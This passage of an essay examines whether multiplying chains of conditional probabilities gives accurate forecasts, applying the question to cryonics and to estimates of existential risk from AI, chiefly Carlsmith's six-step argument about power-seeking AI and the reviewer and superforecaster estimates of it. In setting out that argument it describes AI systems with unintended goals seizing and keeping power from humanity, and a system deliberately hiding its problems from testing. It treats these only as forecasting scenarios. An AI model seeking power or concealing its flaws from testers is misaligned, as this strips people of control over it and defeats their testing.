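Kaufman recalls that Yudkowsky had already accused him of an "unpacking" trick in 2012. The idea is that people give a category more probability when someone divides it into smaller ones, so a detailed list of failures makes failure seem more likely. Yudkowsky added that detailing the paths to success and lumping the failures together could make revival sound almost certain. Another commenter on *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* replied that detail also counteracts people's tendency to overlook ways that plans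 can fail, and suggested unpacking both success and failure. The commenters were discussing a study of how mechanics divide car failures among possible causes, and one wished that somebody had checked the answers against actual statistics. Without such a check, a study can show that a longer list changes people's answers, but not which list makes them more accurate.

Cryonics has no such check either, but one forecast doesn't depend on Kaufman's list. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports that 436 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined estimate of 5.8% for the chance that someone frozen today would wake up with their memories and faculties intact. The median of the six chains was about 7.5%, above the crowd's estimate, though Kaufman's own was far below it. This is weak evidence, because only six people made chains, some of the 436 may have used chains themselves,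 and the crowd's answer had been around 30% in 2021.

### The missing count of past forecasts

One of Yudkowsky's two examples was a forecast he picked after it had gone wrong, and the other was an estimate that nobody can check yet. Kaufman replied that it would take many more examples to find out whether the method helps or hurts, and asked readers for successes and failures. Nobody seems to have published a tally of how past chains compared with what happened. AronT is 75% confident that the post's claims are largely correct, including the claim that chains come out systematically low. AronT had often seen people say that experience proves this, but had found no good evidence for it.

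Testimony in defense of long chains is no stronger than the testimony against them. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled, in a comment quoted under Yudkowsky's post, that the top forecasters used such chains all the time and that nobody thought them inaccurate. But as with other successful forecasters, we can't tell from their scores whether the chains helped.

Kaufman's example of success was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers. If 40% of visitors put something in their basket, half of those start to pay and 80% of those finish, the site sells to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%, of its visitors. Kaufman wrote that such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the total, but gave no figures. A business with an existing site can measure each rate among people who have already passed the earlier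 steps, so its probabilities are conditional without anyone having to imagine that an unexpected step has happened. The funnel therefore supports multiplying measured rates, but is weak evidence about multiplying judgments.

If chains of judged probabilities come out far too low, a fairly small number of them could be enough to show it. Suppose forecasters use chains to give 100 unrelated events a 2% chance each, when the true chance is 8%. There is about an 80% chance that at least six of the events will happen, compared with less than 2% if the forecasts were right. Researchers would have to collect the chains before the outcomes were known, because people remember famous failures like Silver's and forget the successes. They would also need direct forecasts of the same events, made before anyone listed the steps. If those were just as low, the forecasters would have been too skeptical even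 without multiplying.

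## Chains of probabilities for existential risk from AI

The best-known probability chain about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He considers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take power from humanity and keep it. He breaks this into six claims about what happens by 2070 and judges each one assuming the earlier ones are true.

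| Step | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that make plans and understand how power would help them | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
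| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe | That loss destroys most of the potential value of humanity's future | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his estimate above 10%, without new probabilities for the steps.

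Small changes to each step can produce a revision of that size. Raising every step by ten percentage points, with a cap of 99%, gives a product of 12.5%, and lowering every step by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say whether they believe something like the alignment claim at 40% or at 50%. If the errors in the steps were unrelated and typically ten points each, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be off by about 2.4 points.

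Carlsmith also tried larger changes to his inputs. He told commenters that his low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The probabilities in his published steps have a geometric mean of 61%. That mean would have to be 86% to give a total of 40%, and 32% to give a total of 0.1%.

He gives reasons on both sides for most of his numbers. He puts the probability that alignment is difficult at only 40%, partly because he expects testing to reveal many problems, unless a system deliberately hides them. He expects smaller failures to serve as warnings before any failure that does a trillion dollars of damage, but doubts that the least cautious developers will heed them. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so he thinks humanity might well recover from damage on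 that scale.

### Carlsmith's own doubts

Carlsmith knows about the multiple-stage fallacy and warns that he might update too little, avoid very high probabilities, or miss catastrophes that could happen even if some of his claims are false.

He accepts the last point, which makes his product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He would add a percentage point or two for cases such as someone building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He also told a commenter that he didn't think the omitted routes under discussion made up more than half of the risk. If so, including them would at most double the estimate.

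Other doubts made him less worried. The story seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who already worry about AI. He tried to adjust his probabilities roughly for this. Such adjustments are risky in a chain because they compound. Cutting each of six probabilities by a tenth of its value cuts their product by 47%. It is safer to apply a general doubt about the story once, to the final probability.

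To find out whether the number of steps mattered, Carlsmith also restated the argument in three:

- The systems become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%, a little lower because this version doesn't assume strong incentives).
- Dangerous systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%).

These multiply to 4.6%. The shorter list therefore gave a slightly lower estimate than the longer one, whereas it should have given a higher one if the extra steps had lowered his estimate. His six-step figures imply a probability of at least 23% for the final claim in the shorter list, but he gave it 20%.

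This is weak evidence that the number of steps doesn't matter, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in six steps, tried to keep the two versions consistent, and doubted that the exercise removed much bias. A better test would give the three-step version to people who had never seen the six-step one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument into four steps: AI becomes capable enough to be dangerous, some of it develops the wrong goals, some of that seeks power, and humanity loses control.

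Carlsmith also rewrote his claims as reasons why things might go well, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is the same calculation, since any one of those reasons is enough to avoid it. Two of his reviewers wanted a list of everything that has to go right for humanity to reach lasting safety instead. Five requirements at 80% each give only a 33% chance of success. Avoiding extreme probabilities makes this kind of chain too pessimistic, as with the hundred years of survival.

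Carlsmith responds to critics of long chains that a short argument, or a direct forecast, can hide how many things have to be true. Someone who gives an AI takeover by 2070 a 30% chance may not have considered that it requires both dangerous systems and a failed response to the damage they do. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better. The experiments with marbles and bets support him, but the participants knew or had seen the probability of each draw, and Carlsmith had no such evidence about the steps in his argument.

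### Soares and the other reviewers

The short version can also produce a high probability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gave the three claims probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says this is a bit too low, partly because he may not have corrected enough for the multiple-stage fallacy.

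Carlsmith got about 5% from the same three claims, so the number of steps can't explain why Soares's total is 17 times as high. Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the systems becoming possible, 2.7 times for alignment being difficult, and 4.8 times for dangerous systems then causing a catastrophe. Their main disagreement is therefore about how well humanity would cope with dangerous AI.

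Open Philanthropy collected 12 reviews of the report. Their overall estimates range from 0.00002% to Soares's 77%, with a median of about 3%. In 2022 and 2023, Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's claims. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports their final medians. The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's figures and those of the nine reviewers who gave a probability for every step.

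| Step | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 25% to 90% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 90% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.00002% to 65% | 1% |

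Moderate disagreements about the steps multiply into very large ones about the total. Two of the reviewers never differ by more than a factor of five on any step, but their products are 0.4% and 44%. The reviewer with the 44% product was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and gave an overall estimate of 65% instead. The other eight gave totals that match their products apart from rounding, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have estimated without the steps.

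### Correlation between people

AronT compared the reviewers' estimates for each pair of steps and found that 13 of the 15 correlations were positive. Reviewers who thought one step likely tended to think the others likely too. AronT uses this to illustrate the claim that people update too little.

A correlation between people can't show that any one of them updated too little. Suppose one reviewer gives two steps 90% each, and another gives them 30% each. The correlation is perfect, but both may have taken full account of the earlier step, given their different views about AI. Now suppose every reviewer gives the later step 40%, but would have given it 70% if they had properly imagined the earlier one. They have all made the mistake AronT describes, but their identical answers show no correlation. To detect the mistake, researchers would have to compare each person's advance estimate for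 a later step with the same person's estimate once the earlier step has happened.

Correlation between people matters when combining their answers. Averaging the nine reviewers' probabilities for each step and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's probabilities first and then averaging the products gives 11.2%. The second figure is higher because the same few reviewers gave high probabilities for most steps.

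Medians cause a similar problem, because the product of a group's median estimates can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people judge two steps at 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. The medians multiply to 25%, but the individual products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median overall estimate was 1%, but this doesn't by itself show that multiplying made the estimate five times too low. In their first round, the product of the medians was higher than the median overall estimate, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%.

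Two superforecasters gave overall estimates far higher than the product of their own steps. One gave 15%, though the steps multiplied to 0.4%, and the other gave 5%, though the steps multiplied to 0.007%. They may have distrusted the product. But they also gave only 10% and 6% to the claim that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so they may instead have misread that question as asking for the probability of the whole sequence.

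The survey asked superforecasters whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly. That is the right comparison, but someone who has just multiplied six numbers can no longer give a direct answer that is independent of them. A tournament held earlier, in 2022, collected direct estimates from other people who had not first multiplied steps. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that its superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and its experts gave 3%. The superforecasters' figure is below the 1% from the survey with steps, though it excludes catastrophes that leave people alive. So superforecasters give low probabilities for AI risk even when they aren't asked to multiply steps.

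They also answered a question that splits the risk differently. They put a 40% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people in general) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance on catastrophically losing control of it by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their answer for Carlsmith's scenario, but the later deadline and different definition could account for the difference.

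### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a longer chain to estimate the chance of AGI by 2043. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest, whose judges put that chance at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at roughly human cost or less, and they took that cost to mean under $25 an hour.

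| Step by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
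| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that almost any framework with ten factors will give a low number, so they check theirs for two errors: leaving out other routes and failing to update on earlier steps. They argue that they didn't leave out other routes, because their steps don't assume any particular algorithm. They also say they updated on earlier steps. For instance, they gave war and regulation higher probabilities in a world that already has AGI, and assumed much faster construction of chip factories than they otherwise would have.

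The result was far lower than their intuition, but they accepted it over their intuition. Raising the probability of each of the ten steps by ten percentage points, again capped at 99%, still gives only 2.2%. To reach the low end of the judges' range, someone would have to assign substantially higher probabilities than they did to several steps.

By December 2026, events hadn't settled any of the ten steps. The five about inventing and building things can be confirmed early, but they can't be proved false before 2043. The five about avoiding derailment could fail at any time, for example if a war broke out, but they can't be confirmed until 2043.

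Some of the evidence behind the chain is now out of date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance of the necessary algorithms partly from tasks that AI still couldn't do, including driving. They wrote that Waymo had worked on driverless cars for 14 years without reaching human-level performance. Waymo now runs driverless taxis commercially and reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. In December 2025 it recalled the cars' software because some of them had driven past stopped school buses. The rare situations that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about still cause trouble, but their broader doubt about driving looks much too pessimistic.

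Even so, this evidence barely changes their total. The estimate would rise from 0.4% to 0.7% if the necessary algorithms were certain, to 1.7% if fast learning were certain as well, and to 38% if all five technical steps were certain. The step about the cost of running AI has a probability of only 16%, so it is the first place to check whether the estimate is badly wrong.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's chain isn't a replacement for Carlsmith's first step, which requires only systems that beat humans at some powerful tasks. Such systems could be dangerous long before robots are cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected important advances by 2043 and thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

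### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A more recent chain comes from *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger gives a 90% chance that people ever build superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%.

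The blogger denies committing the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that each probability assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that stating this assumption isn't enough. The two 30% figures illustrate the problem. If ordinary training fails, that suggests making AI safe is harder than it seemed, so better methods should look less promising too.

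Suppose there is a 70% chance that the problem is easy, and training and better methods would each work 95% of the time. If it is hard, training works 10% of the time and better methods 20%. Training then works about 70% of the time overall, which matches the blogger's figure. But if training fails, the problem is probably hard, and better methods have only a 29% chance of working, compared with the blogger's 70%. With the other stages unchanged, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.3%. These inputs are invented, and a reader who thinks the two approaches fail for unrelated reasons can keep the lower figure.

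Harms also lists routes to disaster that the stages don't cover, such as people using a well-behaved AI to commit a horrific act. The blogger had separately estimated that risk at 8%, about three times the estimate for the chain. Together, the two estimates put the chance that AI leads to disaster by either route at about 10%.

### How well the record applies

In the experiments on quantities, decomposition helped most when the answer was a very large number that people couldn't picture. Most of the reviewers' estimates of AI risk lie between 0.4% and 65%, which are probabilities people can picture. For someone who thinks the true risk is one in a million, it does resemble an extreme value, but the experiments didn't include tiny probabilities. We also can't decide how extreme the risk is without first estimating it.

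Decomposition also needs parts that are easier to judge than the whole, and it is doubtful that these are. Carlsmith says that his claims aren't precise enough for a prediction market, and that he finds it hard to compare the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building dangerous ones that look attractive. His final claim is largely about ethics. The reviewers disagreed widely about the steps and even more about the product, as people did about Argentine immigrants. Without the most optimistic of the nine reviewers, the highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about five for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, but more than 100 for the product. Nobody asked the reviewers for direct estimates first, so we can't tell whether those would have been closer together.

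An estimator can look up a population or count past customers, but there are no records of how often humanity loses power to AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could use some inputs that were closer to measurements, such as past trends in the cost of computing and a guess that severe depressions come once every 200 years. But such inputs tend to help estimate whether powerful AI will arrive, while the largest disagreements about risk are about what happens afterwards.

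The estimates are also likely to share errors. Carlsmith's estimates for high-impact failures and for disempowerment both depend on how well governments and companies respond to warnings. If he is wrong about that, both estimates will be off in the same direction, and the errors won't cancel.

Yudkowsky complains that people avoid extreme probabilities, but this suspected bias does not matter here. Costello and Watts's noise model provides a rough check. If people misread a tenth of what they remember, a stated 65% corresponds to a true probability of (0.65 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 69%. The table applies this correction to every step and caps the results at 99%.

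| Chain | Steps | Published steps multiplied | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 3 | 77% | 92% |
| Carlsmith | 6 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 5 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 10 | 0.40% | 0.27% |

The correction hardly changes Carlsmith's estimate, but it lowers the two lowest estimates further because it reduces the probabilities of the unlikely steps in their chains. So if the estimates from these chains are too low, a reluctance to give extreme answers probably isn't the main reason. However, the noise model describes judgments about remembered events and may not fit forecasts about AI.

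Updating too little could matter more. The Princeton students who only supposed an election result gave answers about 12% too low in relative terms. If Carlsmith made the same error on each of his five conditional steps, correcting it would raise his estimate from 5% to about 9%. The evidence for that correction is thin, but it suggests that correcting a plausible failure to update could roughly double the estimate, but not multiply it by ten.

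### Reasons to decompose besides accuracy

A chain can be useful even if it doesn't give a better number, because it shows where people disagree. The superforecasters gave a 42% chance that Carlsmith's first three claims would all hold, twice his 21%. But they gave only 0.5% to the rest of the sequence, compared with his 25%. Compared with him, they expect dangerous AI to be more tempting to build but much easier to survive. Someone who saw only the overall estimates, their 1% and his 5%, might have wasted time arguing with them about timelines.

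The written reviews didn't change Carlsmith's mind much, so locating a disagreement doesn't necessarily resolve it. The two sides can also be uncertain about different things. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and skeptics. The questions most likely to change the worried group's minds were about alignment, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI seeks power. Progress on one group's questions would often not change the other group's views.

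Separate steps also make it easier to revise an estimate. A reader who thinks progress since 2021 has raised the probability of the timelines step from 65% to 95% can replace that number and get an overall estimate of 7.5%. But the other steps may need to change too. Soares thought humanity's odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070, presumably because people would have more time to prepare. If he is right, earlier arrival should raise the later probabilities, and 7.5% is too low.

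None of this is evidence that the total is accurate. Two people can agree on every step and both be wrong, and a chain that is easy to revise can still start with inaccurate probabilities.

### Making an estimate of this kind

Anyone who estimates AI risk can get some of these benefits, without relying on a single multiplied figure, by estimating the risk directly before building a chain. If the direct estimate is 20% and a six-step chain then gives 3%, the estimator can look for why they differ. The geometric mean of her step probabilities is 56%, and it would have to be 76% for the chain to give 20%. If she finds 76% implausible, her direct estimate may have included a route to catastrophe that the chain leaves out, or it may have had little basis.

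A second chain with a different number of steps is a useful check, particularly if someone else writes it without seeing the first. One of the two could list what has to go right for humanity to stay safe. If the chain for disaster gives 5% and the chain for safety implies a 60% chance of disaster, at least one of them probably includes a step that isn't necessary for its outcome, or a probability that doesn't properly account for the earlier steps, and averaging the two results would hide the error.

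Routes outside the chain need their own estimate, even a crude one. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two to his 5% to cover them. Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misuse at 8%, far above the 2.6% from the chain. A product shown alone should have a label such as "by this route" so that readers don't mistake it for the total risk.

The range should show what happens if the steps are wrong in the same direction. Carlsmith found that drawing each step at random from its own range gave a narrower spread than combining all the low values or all the high values, and warned that random draws miss some correlations. Moving every step in his chain down or up by ten percentage points gives 1.6% to 12.5%, and his own low-end and high-end inputs gave 0.1% to 40%. A reader deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk will often learn more from these ranges than from his 5% estimate.
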